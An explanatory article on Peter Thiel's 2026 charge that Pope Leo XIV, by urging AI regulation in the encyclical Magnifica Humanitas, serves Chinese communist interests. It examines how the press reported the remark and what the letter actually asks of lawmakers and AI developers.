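# Peter Thiel's claim that Pope Leo XIV serves Chinese communist interests by calling for AI regulation

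## The people, the letter and the festival

On 30 June 2026 the American investor Peter Thiel told an audience at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado that Pope Leo XIV was "working for the Chinese Communists". He was referring to the Pope's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in which Leo calls for governments to regulate artificial intelligence and for the world to "disarm" it. Thiel reasoned that Americans might heed the letter while China's leaders ignored it, which would slow only the American side in the AI race.

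### Leo XIV and the authority of an encyclical

Leo XIV is the first pope from the United States, so Thiel was accusing a fellow American of helping their country's main rival. Born Robert Francis Prevost in Chicago, Leo belongs to the Augustinian order, worked for years as a missionary in Peru and became pope on 8 May 2025. He took his name from Leo XIII, who led the Church during the industrial upheavals of the late nineteenth century. In the address printed in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo XIV described AI as a transformation of similar magnitude to industrialisation, perhaps with greater consequences.

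An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope. The National Catholic Register, an American Catholic newspaper, describes it as a pastoral letter written mainly to bishops, but also to Catholics generally and to everyone else, usually to suggest how Church teaching applies to a modern problem. The subjects vary widely, and *Magnifica Humanitas explained*, by the English and Welsh aid agency CAFOD, mentions an 1893 letter on the study of Scripture and Pope Francis's 2015 letter on care for the earth.

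An encyclical carries different weight for different readers. Encyclicals belong to the pope's "ordinary" teaching, not to the rare solemn definitions that the Church holds to be infallible. *A Complete Guide to Pope Leo's First Encyclical*, from the Catholic publisher Ascension Press, cites the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, which says Catholics owe ordinary teaching "religious assent". That means serious and respectful acceptance, though less than they owe to dogma. Other Christians are only invited to treat the letter as serious reflection. Thiel is a Protestant, and as the National Catholic Reporter (a different newspaper from the Register) points out, he owes the Pope no obedience.

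An encyclical has no legal force over a state. A Catholic senator can vote against everything in it without breaking any law, and the Vatican cannot fine a company or inspect a data center. Leo can affect AI policy, in Washington or in Beijing, only by persuading people.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The title means "Magnificent Humanity", and the subtitle refers to safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. The letter has five chapters and about 42,000 words, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026). Leo addresses it to Catholics, other Christians and "men and women of goodwill". The Vatican first issued it in eight languages, which did not include Chinese.

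Leo signed the letter on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things"). Leo XIII was responding to the exploitation of workers during the Industrial Revolution, and he set out principles on human dignity and the rights of labour. Catholics widely regard *Rerum Novarum* as the foundation of the Church's social teaching, its doctrine on economic and political life. By choosing the anniversary, Leo XIV was comparing AI to the factory system, as a change in how people live and work that the Church has something to say about.

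He released the text on 25 May, in the Vatican's New Synod Hall. Popes have mostly left such presentations to cardinals, but Leo attended and spoke. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, attracted the most attention of the guests. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that Olah acknowledged that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers like himself, and said that AI companies need "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He also called some aspects of advanced systems "mysterious, even unsettling", because researchers keep finding behaviour in them that they do not fully understand. Leo thanked him by name and accepted what he described as Olah's invitation "to walk together".

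Olah's presence had some precedent, since Church leaders had been meeting executives from Google, LinkedIn and other Silicon Valley firms for nearly a decade in the Minerva Dialogues. Speakers at the event included two cardinals who head Vatican departments and two academic theologians, who were sharply critical. Anna Rowlands of Durham University asked how to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few", and Léocadie Lushombo of Santa Clara University discussed the mines in the Global South that supply minerals for AI hardware.

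Leo said he had chosen the word "disarm" to get attention, and it was widely repeated. By disarming AI, he means freeing it from monopoly control and from the competition for geopolitical or commercial dominance, not giving up the technology. He told the hall, "Let's not fear artificial intelligence."

### Peter Thiel

Thiel co-founded the online payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. He was Facebook's first outside investor and an early investor in Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, as Benn Steil of the Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *Fukuyama, Thiel, and the Revenge of the Last Man* (2026). Governments are among Palantir's largest customers. The US Army, American intelligence agencies and the immigration enforcement service use its software, and in 2025 the Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's products over ten years.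 Thiel therefore has a financial interest in how freely the American state buys and uses AI. This is a reason to examine his argument with some care, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Thiel's political connections are as important as his companies. *JD Vance’s puppet master having a very normal one* (2026), a hostile blog post from Lawyers, Guns & Money, quotes at length from CNN's report on the Aspen event, which describes him as an early supporter of Donald Trump in Silicon Valley. He did still more for JD Vance, now the vice president. Vance worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm Thiel co-founded, and Thiel gave $15 million to a political action committee backing Vance's 2022 Senate campaign in Ohio.

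Vance also has a religious tie to Thiel. He is a convert to Catholicism, and in his 2026 memoir, *Communion*, he credits Thiel as a major figure in the spiritual journey that led him to the Church. Vance is probably the most powerful American politician who can be asked, as a Catholic, to give religious assent to Leo's encyclical. But Thiel, who helped bring him to both the Church and office, now accuses Leo of serving Beijing.

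Thiel's dislike of limits on technology long predates Leo's letter. At the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, a gathering on the future of advanced technology, he dismissed as "hysterical" a writer's fears about what unrestrained bioscience might do to human beings. According to Steil, Thiel believed at the time that holding back technological progress to protect humanity would only impoverish and enslave it. More recently, Thiel has put the same view in religious terms in lectures on the Antichrist, including a series in Rome in March 2026, a few blocks from the Vatican.

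### Francis Fukuyama and the end of history

Francis Fukuyama, the Stanford University political scientist who sat beside Thiel in Aspen, is the writer Thiel called hysterical in 2009. He became famous for a 1989 article, "The End of History?", which he expanded into the 1992 book *The End of History and the Last Man*. As the Cold War ended, he argued that liberal democracy combined with a market economy had no serious ideological rival left. By "History" he meant the long contest over how best to organise a society, so wars and crises could still happen after it ended. The "Last Man", a figure borrowed from Nietzsche, is the comfortable citizen of the resulting world, who wants to make money and has lost interest in political struggle.

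Thiel has changed his mind about this thesis, and the reason he gives is China. In a public conversation with Fukuyama in 2012 he said that the end of history struck him as "very much true today". He thought at the time that economic globalisation was spreading the developed world's political model along with its goods. By 2024 he was telling the journalist Bari Weiss that Fukuyama's book had "got it completely wrong". He suggested 2017 as the year in which the end of history might itself have ended, and connected this with Xi Jinping's becoming in effect president for life. (China's legislature formally removed the limit on presidential terms in March 2018.)

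Steil is arguing that Thiel's career discredits Fukuyama's theory, but the remarks he quotes show the shift clearly enough. By 2026 Thiel thought that China offered a durable authoritarian alternative to liberal democracy. This gave him much more reason to worry about which country builds the best AI than he would have had if he expected China to drift towards liberal democracy.

### The Aspen Ideas Festival

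The festival is a week of talks and panels that the Aspen Institute, an American nonprofit, has run in the Colorado mountains since 2005. The 2026 festival ran from 25 June to 1 July and took its theme from the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence. Aspen Institute Germany described it as a meeting of leaders from government, business, academia, the media and the arts, with AI and democratic resilience among the topics.

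A regular pass to either of the festival's two parts costs $5,200, and a patron pass, which covers both parts and a separate health conference, costs $15,000, according to the festival's registration page, Aspen Ideas. Anthony Hesselius, the executive producer, told Aspen Public Radio's Regan Mertz that the ethos of the event was "to bring together disparate opinions" (*Aspen Ideas Festival looks at America’s past 250 years, and its future*, 2026).

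A press release from the Aspen Institute (2024) had already listed Thiel among that year's speakers, along with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and John Kerry, the former secretary of state. Thiel's 2026 session with Fukuyama was titled "Humanity at the End of History", according to ChinaTechNews' *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV* (2026). So Thiel made the charge against the Pope in live conversation, before a paying audience that had come to hear strong views, rather than in a written argument.

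### What people mean by an AI race

The charge makes little sense without the idea of an AI race between the United States and China. People who speak of this race see the development of AI as a contest in which being ahead brings lasting power. "Ahead" can mean having the most capable models, the most computing chips, or the widest use of AI across the economy or the armed forces. A country can lead on one of these measures and trail on another, and people who talk about the race often do not specify which they mean.

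The argument mainly assumes that a lead in AI turns into an economic or military advantage over the rival, and that this advantage lasts because the leading country can use its AI to stay ahead or can act before the other catches up. If both assumptions are true, a delay of even a few months could be damaging, and the worst kind of rule is one-sided restraint, which binds one competitor while the other carries on. A rule that slowed both countries equally would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged, so a proposal's effect on the competition depends largely on whether it would bind one country or both in practice.

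Thiel complained that the encyclical threatened to slow one side of the "race between the U.S. and China", according to the National Catholic Reporter, citing CNN. Leo objects to the race itself and wants AI freed from competition for dominance. Both men borrow from the Cold War. Thiel sees two powers in a contest that one of them will win, whereas Leo compares his appeal to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. The comparison does not settle the matter in Leo's favour, because an encyclical does not bind the United States and China as the main nuclear arms treaties of that period bound the United States and the Soviet Union.

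### Key dates

- 25 May 2026: Leo XIV presents *Magnifica Humanitas* at the Vatican.
- 30 June 2026: Thiel makes the charge in Aspen, on stage with Fukuyama.
- 2 July 2026: CNN publishes its account of the session, Tommy Walters's *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (2026).
- 24 September 2026: Thiel repeats the charge in Berlin, as Christopher Hale reports in *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists* (2026).
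- 15 October 2026: Fortune publishes Sasha Tuddenham's *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (2026), on Thiel's closed-door lectures in Nashville.

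## What Thiel said in Aspen and how the press reported it

Thiel and Fukuyama spoke on Tuesday 30 June, the day before the festival closed, under the title "Humanity at the End of History". Aspen Public Radio (2026) had planned live and same-day broadcasts of selected sessions that week, but this one was what CNN called a "nonrecorded panel", at which reporters could take notes. CNN's Tommy Walters published his account on Thursday 2 July, and almost every later description of the session is based on it.

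Much of the coverage relies on Walters's CNN article. Outlets on both the American right and left credit CNN and take their quotations about the Pope from it. If Walters had misheard a phrase or left out a qualification, they would all have repeated the mistake. He probably has the substance right, because Hale reported that Thiel made the same charge again in Berlin in September. But there is no recording to check his account of Thiel's exact wording and tone in Aspen.

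### The words about the Pope

In Walters's account, which mostly paraphrases his reasoning, Thiel argued that Leo's message might sway some Americans but hardly anyone in China, and so hold back only the American side of the competition. He concluded that Leo is "working for the Chinese Communists".

That last phrase is the strongest evidence of what Thiel said, because Walters put it in quotation marks and CNN used it in the headline. Even so, it is only a fragment of five or six words. People who weren't in the room can't tell whether Thiel said flatly that the Pope is working for the Communists or said that the Pope's call for AI regulation amounts to that.

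Thiel probably did not use the word "agent" himself. Walters wrote in his opening sentence that Thiel had accused Leo of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent", but journalists sometimes put quotation marks around a phrase to show that the idea is the speaker's and not the newspaper's, even if the wording is not. When Walters reports the remark itself, he quotes "working for", and he uses "agent" again only in his own description of how the audience reacted.

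Two translations of the article also use "agent" only when summarizing Thiel's remarks. CNN Chile's *Peter Thiel acusa al Papa León XIV* (2026), a condensed Spanish version, puts the words about working for the Chinese Communists in quotation marks in its text but uses "Chinese agent" without them. The Russian columnist Vladimir Ovchinsky (2026) translated most of the CNN report in *«Нетрадиционный» взгляд Питера Тиля на Папу Римского* (roughly, "Peter Thiel's 'Untraditional' View of the Pope"), where "agent" appears only in CNN's summaries. No source quotes Thiel using the word "agent" that day, though he may have.

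"Inadvertently" is CNN's word, since Walters left it outside the quotation marks. He also wrote later in the article that Thiel accused Leo of unintentionally advancing Chinese interests. Thiel may have said something to this effect, or Walters may have inferred it from the argument, which is about the encyclical's effects and doesn't depend on Leo's intentions. The distinction between intentional and unintentional help matters because someone who works for a foreign government normally knows it. Thiel's use of "useful idiot" in Berlin suggests that Walters understood him correctly.

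According to Walters, the audience laughed when Thiel cast the Pope as a Chinese agent. ChinaTechNews took the laughter as a sign that the line was a deliberate provocation, which worked "because it sounded outrageous". This is plausible, but we can't tell from Walters's report whether people were laughing with Thiel or at him. Their laughter also doesn't mean that he was joking. He gave reasons for the charge and repeated it three months later in another country, which would be unusual for a mere quip.

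### The rest of the conversation

CNN's headline was about the remark on Leo, but most of Walters's article is about whether Western democracy is failing. Thiel and Fukuyama argued about institutions in Aspen, whereas their 2012 debate was mainly about the economy. Thiel thought then that technological progress had stalled, and they discussed income inequality, the disappointments of clean energy, and American infrastructure projects, such as high-speed rail, that never seem to get finished.

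Fukuyama thought the greatest danger was giving up the institutions that have sustained democracy. Thiel replied that these institutions had come to cause paralysis, and that decades of technological stagnation had made Western politics unstable. He said politics had gone crazy in strange ways, which he took as a sign of something deeper. Walters noted that some writers see a kind of techno-authoritarianism in Thiel's views, which combine distrust of democratic institutions with enthusiasm for rule by an elite.

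Fukuyama also argued that liberal democracy remains the best political system people have, despite growing extremism. Thiel replied that democratic socialists would take over the Democratic Party. As background, Walters mentioned Zohran Mamdani's 2025 election as mayor of New York and a series of primary victories by democratic socialists in 2026. Although he was an early supporter of Donald Trump, Thiel then said that the Republican Party was less important and that the country would be finished once democratic socialists took over the Democratic Party.

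Four days before the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence, Thiel also gave his account of the American Revolution. Protesters against Trump were calling for the rule of law and no kings. Thiel thought they had the history wrong, because the colonists had rebelled more against an all-powerful British Parliament than against George III. He described the Constitution as a remedy for Britain's "tyrannical rule of lawyers", and the presidency as designed to be "more powerful than King George III".

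Thiel cited the European Union as an example of what happens without such an office. He described it as a stagnant bureaucracy where people are like background characters in a video game, unable to decide anything for themselves. He said the EU has the rule of law, which he compared to a bad AI.

These remarks help explain his comment about the Pope. Leo wants stronger international oversight of AI, and Thiel evidently dislikes government by rules in general, so he would probably have objected to the encyclical even if he had no concerns about China. His argument about China may still be sincere, but it was not his only reason for rejecting the oversight Leo wants.

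### The claim about Anthropic

While defending Palantir in Aspen, Thiel made a second accusation, against the AI company Anthropic. He denied that Palantir is inextricably tied to the American "deep state", a hostile name for the permanent officials who supposedly hold power no matter who wins elections. He called the company's leaders "loyal-dissident-type people" and said that neither he nor its chief executive, Alex Karp, has a security clearance. He thought the enormous influence of technology companies was one of the good things about the United States because it spreads power across the country. He did not want everything to merge in Washington, as in Rome or Russia.

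Thiel gave Anthropic as his example of a separate centre of power. *Billionaire Tech Mogul Peter Thiel Warns Woke AI Company Anthropic Could Rig 2028 Election* (2026), by Ben Kew for the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit, quotes his remarks in English. Thiel described Anthropic as a "woke liberal company" that was "winning the AI race" and spoke of it using its models to "rig the elections in 2028" in the Democrats' favour. He added that it would "completely outwit" anything Elon Musk tried to do for the other side through X, his social network.

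CNN Chile states that Thiel made the accusation without evidence, and Kew does not mention any. It is also unclear what Thiel was alleging. His comparison with Musk and X suggests that he meant influence over what voters read and believe rather than false vote counts, but "rig" normally implies fraud. The accounts also differ on how definite he was. Kew wrote that Anthropic "could" do it, in Ovchinsky's translation Thiel predicts that it will, and in CNN Chile's version the company is already planning to.

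Anthropic declined to comment and referred reporters to an earlier blog post on election integrity and political bias. Neither Kew nor CNN Chile identifies the post, but the company had written on these subjects before. Fortune (2025) described one post in which Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. In another, from February 2024, the company discussed testing Claude against election misuse, including misinformation and bias. Such posts cover how Claude handles politics and what outsiders might do with it. Thiel's accusation was about what Anthropic itself would choose to do, so an old post could answer it only indirectly, though he had given the company nothing specific to rebut.

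Thiel's talk of election rigging went further than the suspicions people close to the Trump administration had voiced earlier. Fortune reported in 2025 that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology and attempting "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit itself.

Thiel's praise for Anthropic's position in the race is also somewhat at odds with what he said about Leo. Chris Olah, one of the company's founders, had spoken at the launch of the encyclical five weeks before, so the company Thiel placed in the lead was also the American company that had most visibly welcomed the Pope's criticism. This proves little about the effects of the encyclical, since the encyclical had hardly had time to slow anyone down.

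### How other outlets retold the story

CNN sells its reports to local stations, and KTVZ in Oregon and KRDO in Colorado ran Walters's article on 2 July under CNN's headline. By the end of the next day, outlets in several countries had published versions of the story. In the United States, the right-wing site Breitbart published Lucas Nolan's *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo of Serving as Chinese Communist Agent* (2026), and the left-leaning site Raw Story published *Billionaire Trump ally melts down in spat with pope* (2026). Forbes México published Siladitya Ray's *Multimillonario Peter Thiel ataca postura del Papa sobre la IA* (2026), the Swiss site Watson published Michael Kern's *Peter Thiel* (2026), and Pakistan's The News International published *Tech billionaire accuses Pope Leo XIV of aiding China on AI* (2026). The table lists these outlets' headlines alongside those of CNN and three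 other outlets, with the Spanish, German and Russian headlines translated into English.

| Outlet | Country or subject | The charge in the headline | What else the headline or the line below it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (Walters) | United States | "working for the Chinese Communists" | Aspen |
| Breitbart (Nolan) | United States | "Serving as Chinese Communist Agent" | AI |
| Raw Story | United States | "Working for Chinese communists" | Thiel "melts down" |
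| CNN Chile | Chile | acting as a "Chinese communist agent" | The forecast about the Democratic Party |
| Forbes México (Ray) | Mexico | "works for the Chinese communists" | Regulation might slow only one side of the race |
| The News International | Pakistan | "aiding China on AI" | Thiel's support for Trump and Vance |
| Watson (Kern) | Switzerland | "works for the Chinese Communists" | Nothing further |
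| ChinaTechNews | Site about Chinese technology | acting as a "Chinese Communist Agent" | "AI Rules" |
| Zavtra (Ovchinsky) | Russia | None | Thiel's "untraditional" view of the Pope, and Fukuyama's theory |

None of these headlines includes "inadvertently" or mentions the laughter. Leaving out the adverb is defensible for the outlets that quoted "working for", since those are Thiel's words and the adverb is CNN's. It is more misleading in the headlines that use "agent". Breitbart, CNN Chile and ChinaTechNews took CNN's summary but dropped "inadvertently", so a charge of unwitting help now sounds like an accusation of espionage. CNN Chile and ChinaTechNews also kept the quotation marks, so a reader would naturally assume the phrase was Thiel's.

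Readers who went past the headline often got a more accurate story. Nolan restored "inadvertently" in his second paragraph and credited CNN. He also added a passage from an earlier Breitbart article that summarised the encyclical with some sympathy, including Leo's comparison of AI development to the Tower of Babel. CNN Chile's article includes the qualifier "inadvertently" too, and reports the laughter. The coverage therefore misled mainly people who saw only a headline, who are probably the majority for a story like this one.

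Among the headlines that did not quote Thiel, the one in The News International came closest to his argument, because someone can aid a country without meaning to and the phrase "on AI" limits the charge to that subject. Forbes México quoted Thiel in its headline and explained directly below it why he thought a papal letter could help Beijing.

Nothing in Walters's article supports Raw Story's phrase "melts down." The article describes Thiel making a series of provocative claims to an audience that found one of them funny. "Spat" is also misleading because it implies an exchange, and the Vatican had not responded to CNN's requests for comment.

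The next sentence in Raw Story, which reports that Thiel told the festival the Pope was inadvertently serving as an agent, also appears word for word in Asia Times and in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. All three sites ran the same article, which keeps CNN's qualifier but makes Thiel's reasoning a little stronger than Walters did. In Walters's account the encyclical might slow one side, while in the version that Common Dreams and Asia Times share, the United States might lose the race.

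Other outlets changed whom Leo was supposed to influence. Walters wrote "some Americans", as far as one can tell from Ovchinsky's translation. In the National Catholic Reporter's account, Leo would influence American policymakers while Chinese leaders would not listen, and in CNN Chile's he would influence the West as a whole. The differences matter because Thiel's argument requires Leo's persuasion to slow AI development, and a pope might well persuade some American Catholics without changing any votes in Congress.

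Within a few days, a Substack post by developia had changed the charge in its title, *peter thiel called the pope a communist*. Thiel is not reported to have called Leo a communist, though the text of the post gives his reasoning correctly. The post also mentions the audience's laughter just after the claim about Anthropic, whereas Walters reported that the audience laughed at the remark about the Pope.

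The Russian version, in the nationalist newspaper Zavtra, is an odd mixture. The word "untraditional" in Ovchinsky's headline plays on the usual Russian euphemism for being gay, which he applies to Thiel in his first sentence. He then mentions Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist, a secret society Thiel is supposed to have founded, and his move to Argentina. The rest is a long and mostly sober translation of CNN, so his readers learned about the Revolution, the EU, Palantir and the argument with Fukuyama, much of which other outlets left out.

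He made one misleading change. He replaced CNN's "nonrecorded panel" with "closed discussion" and omitted the sentence about reporters taking notes. A Russian reader would think someone had leaked remarks from a private meeting, when Thiel was speaking to a festival audience with journalists present.

The translations of Thiel's remarks also differ. In CNN Chile, he says that the country is over when the Democratic Party falls, and in Ovchinsky, that it will come to an end when the party disappears. "Falls" could mean only that the party loses power or is taken over, rather than that it ceases to exist. Translating either version back into English does not produce a direct quotation from Thiel.

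Some later accounts also have the wrong date. developia, for example, puts the speech on 2 July, the day CNN published its report. The mistake is easy to make because Walters wrote only that Thiel had spoken "on Tuesday", and other outlets copied the phrase into articles dated from 3 to 6 July. The caption on CNN's photograph of Thiel on stage gives the date as 30 June, as do Ovchinsky and the National Catholic Reporter. Aspen Public Radio listed its festival broadcasts as running from Tuesday 23 June to Wednesday 1 July, so the Tuesday in between was 30 June, and the festival was over by 2 July.

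## What the encyclical asks of governments and AI developers

Reporters covering Thiel's remarks usually described the encyclical in only a phrase. The News International mentioned the Pope's calls for "stronger international oversight" of AI, and ChinaTechNews wrote that he wanted "tighter international rules". Leo does want both AI laws and cooperation between countries, but he discusses them in different parts of the letter. His central requests to lawmakers and developers are in paragraphs 102 to 111. He discusses relations between states in the fifth and final chapter, alongside war.

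### Law and accountability

Leo thinks good intentions are too weak a safeguard. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* quotes him as writing that "It is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract". He asks for "robust legal frameworks", oversight by independent bodies, users who understand the technology, and politicians who accept their share of the responsibility for it.

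AI companies already publish principles and safety policies, but they can usually rewrite them when they like. A law takes that choice away, and independent oversight means someone other than the developer checks compliance. PBS accordingly described Leo as calling for external regulation of the companies' work. Besides law and oversight, Leo's conditions include informed users, who need education and honest information from the companies, and a political system that takes responsibility, which requires politicians who are willing to act.

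None of the four conditions mentions an international body. National parliaments make most binding law, so this is mainly a request to them, and to the European Union where its members have given it the power to legislate. Leo also doesn't specify in this sentence what lawmakers should enact. One country might require developers to publish test results, while another might ban the release of every new model until an inspector approved it. Both could call their laws robust, though inspection would take developers far more time. In the address published by the Holy See Press Office, Leo said that the Church does not have "technical answers" and does not want to displace the experts, which helps explain why he isn't more specific.

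He also wants accountability at every stage. In his address, he spoke of algorithms that block people's access to healthcare, employment and security because the underlying data reflect prejudice. Suppose a hiring program keeps rejecting qualified applicants from one neighbourhood. The employer can blame the developer, the developer can blame whoever supplied the data, and the applicants may find that nobody has to explain the rejections. If each party had to answer for its own part, it would be harder for all of them to escape blame.

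Leo's concern with responsibility extends to the mining behind AI hardware, which his letter criticizes. Léocadie Lushombo took up that criticism at the launch. "Yes, AI can very easily be colonial," she said, according to Catholic News Service. Helping people who live near the mines would require action by mining companies, their customers and the governments of the countries where the mines are, rather than a law on chatbots.

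### Slower adoption

In paragraph 106, Leo calls for prudence, rigorous evaluation and "even, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI", which is the closest he comes in this part of the letter to asking anyone to slow down. He adds that such a call is not opposition. The headline of NTD's *Pope Says Slower Pace of Developing AI Might Be Needed* (2026) replaces "adopting" with "developing", although the article quotes Leo's own word.

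In this sentence, Leo asks for caution mainly from those who adopt AI, such as hospitals, schools, employers, government offices and armies, rather than from those who develop it. The most capable models are developed by a fairly small number of companies. A hospital could wait a year for better evidence on a diagnostic tool while the company that made it went on training the next version. A reader who saw only NTD's headline would think Leo had asked the companies to slow down.

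A request for slower adoption can still seem harmful to someone who worries about an AI race. Wide use of AI is one measure of being ahead, and customers who wait provide less revenue for building new models. Developers would also still face the laws and outside oversight that Leo wants. But he asks people to slow down only "at times," when they have reason to, and he calls for no general pause and sets no date.

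### Who chooses the values, and who owns the data

Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system act according to intended goals or values. Companies often present it as a technical problem. In paragraph 107, Leo objects that alignment is not enough if a few people decide what the system should be aligned with. Developers could align a model perfectly with their own values and still be imposing those values on hundreds of millions of users who had no say.

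At the launch, Chris Olah of Anthropic partly agreed with Leo's objection. He acknowledged that computer scientists alone cannot determine the ethical boundaries of AI, and asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". Leo's objection goes further, because a company can listen to its critics and still do what it had planned. If the problem is that too few people decide, others need some power over the decision.

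It is much less clear who those others should be. Elected governments are the obvious candidates, but they change every few years and disagree with one another about issues such as religion, sex and free speech. An authoritarian government could also use the same argument, that private companies should not choose a nation's values, to make a model repeat its propaganda. Leo has identified a real problem with leaving alignment to developers, but a country that agreed with him would still have to design an alternative.

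Paragraph 108 treats data as a shared good. This resembles an old principle of Catholic social teaching, the universal destination of goods, which holds that the earth's goods are meant for everyone and that private property is legitimate but must serve this purpose. The idea might apply to AI because models learn from text, images and records that a vast number of people produced, while a few companies collect most of the benefit. PBS reported that Leo repeatedly criticised the concentration of power and data in a few private hands, and that he saw it as a particular danger to children and the most vulnerable.

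Treating data as a shared good can't mean letting anyone take it. Medical records are valuable for research, but publishing them would seriously harm patients. Governments could instead give approved researchers supervised access, require large companies to share some data with competitors, or let communities bargain over how companies use their records. These policies would have quite different effects on American AI companies, and some might help the smaller ones.

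### What "disarming" AI means

In paragraph 110, Leo defines disarming AI as freeing it from monopoly control and the contest for dominance. In his address he put it more starkly, as freeing AI from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

He also writes in this paragraph that regulation alone is not enough. A country could pass every law he asks for and still have an AI industry that was armed in his sense. This complicates the way some of the press read him. The Next Web's *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* says that within a day people in financial and political capitals were treating the letter as an analysis of technology regulation, and that Leo was directly addressing governments, parliaments and the heads of the largest AI companies. They had good reason to read it that way, given what he says about law.

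Two rival powers might, for instance, regulate chatbots strictly at home while each builds autonomous weapons to use against the other. Regulation can also strengthen a monopoly if only the largest companies can afford the paperwork. Transferring control from companies to the state would not be enough either. PBS noted that, at the time of the launch, Anthropic was in a legal battle with the Trump administration over access to its technology. Whichever side won such a dispute could still use AI to dominate others.

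Leo's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons is helpful up to a point. He said that every great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control", and that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone. His comparison therefore covers both the bombs that the Church wants countries to give up and the nuclear energy they may keep. But inspectors can count warheads, whereas the same AI model might translate letters and help pick bombing targets. If a government promised to free its AI from the pursuit of dominance, other governments would find the promise very hard to check because it would be about the government's purposes.

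### War and diplomacy

In chapter five, Leo discusses AI in weapons, the need for diplomacy and the crisis of multilateralism, which is the practice of countries handling common problems through shared rules and institutions such as the United Nations. His requests in this chapter are therefore mainly to governments in their dealings with one another, and only indirectly to companies.

His clearest reason for wanting such cooperation is the danger of autonomous weapons. In his address he said he had heard troubling accounts of increasingly autonomous weapons that are practically beyond effective human control. A national law can stop a country's own army from using them, but it can't protect that country from anyone else's. Pope Francis had also made these weapons a priority. In a June 2024 speech to G7 leaders, he urged them to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately ban their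 use.

Leo also criticises "a supposed political realism". Realists in international relations hold that states have to look after themselves because no authority above them can enforce agreements. They therefore consider it reckless for a country to hold back and trust its rival to do the same. Leo calls this realism "supposed" because he doubts that it is as realistic as its supporters believe.

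Thiel makes this kind of realist argument. In September he said that the Communist Party of China "is not going to listen to the pope", according to *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026). Leo would presumably reply that this is why governments need diplomacy, since Chinese leaders who ignore an encyclical may still negotiate over their own security. Calling the sceptics' realism "supposed" doesn't establish whether they would, which is an empirical question.

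A difference between the two parts of the letter also gives Thiel's reading some support. Diplomacy aims at commitments that bind several countries. But in the sentence where Leo asks for robust legal frameworks and independent oversight, he does not say that a country should wait for its rivals to do the same, so an American legislator could act on his request immediately.

In his address, Leo names neither the United States nor China. The only present-day country he mentions is Peru, when he recalls his time there. He does mention a division between "richer countries and poorer ones", and he wants them to build the future together. For Leo, most of the world's people live in neither the United States nor China, and they have an interest in AI whichever country wins the contest between the two. Someone who thinks mainly about that contest will find it evasive that he names neither country.

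### How well "international regulation" describes the letter

The table sorts the requests by the kind of action each would need. Some could go in more than one row, because a legislature could make a good corporate practice a legal duty.

| Kind of request | What Leo asks for | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| National law | Robust legal frameworks and independent oversight | Parliaments and regulators |
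| International agreement | Diplomacy and multilateral cooperation, including on AI in weapons | Governments acting together |
| Corporate conduct | Accountability at every stage, a wider say in the values behind alignment (107), data treated as a shared good (108) | AI developers and companies that hold data |
| Moral appeal | Slower adoption where prudence calls for it (106), informed users, disarming AI (110) | Everyone who builds, buys or uses AI |

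The phrase "strict international regulation" fits only part of this, and PBS's "robust regulation" is closer to the text. "Regulation" is accurate, and "strict" is a fair if slightly harsh equivalent of Leo's "robust". "International" is the least accurate word. It has some basis in chapter five and in the nuclear comparison, but national laws alone could meet his most widely quoted demand for regulation.

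The phrase would better describe one of Francis's requests. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he urged countries to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. Leo proposed no treaty, inspectorate or new agency in his address at the launch.

The press wording makes Thiel's argument look weaker than it is. International rules that bound both the United States and China would slow China too, so he could hardly call them one-sided. His objection is stronger against the national laws, which the United States might adopt alone.

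### Babel, Jerusalem and subsidiarity

Leo contrasts two biblical building projects. In Genesis, people who share one language set out to make a name for themselves by building a city and a tower that reaches to heaven. God confuses their language and scatters them, leaving the city, Babel, unfinished. Applied to AI development, the story suggests a single grand project that serves its builders' ambition.

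The other project is the rebuilding of Jerusalem. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, returns to find the city's walls in ruins and organises their repair. In the biblical account, priests, goldsmiths and perfume-makers all work on the walls, many of them on the stretch opposite their own houses. Leo said in his address that Nehemiah's example "invites each and everyone to do their part". He linked it to the 2017 floods in northern Peru, from which he learned that rebuilding also means restoring trust between people.

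Leo takes from the story only the way the people shared the work, and he adds that Nehemiah's walls do not justify "closures or divisions". He needed to add this because Nehemiah was building a city's defences. His neighbours were threatening to attack, and the Bible describes his labourers working with one hand and holding a weapon in the other. A supporter of the AI race could reasonably read this as a story about a people who kept building, and stayed armed, because they had enemies.

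That way of working resembles subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions belong at the most local level able to make them well. Pius XI gave the principle its classic formulation in 1931, when Fascist Italy and the Soviet Union were bringing more of social life under state control. Applied to AI, it would let a school decide whether its pupils may use a chatbot for their essays, and a hospital and its doctors decide how far to rely on a diagnostic program. It is a reason against both handing all such decisions to a central authority and leaving them to a few companies in California. This part of Leo's thinking is therefore relevant to the fear that his proposals lead to world government.

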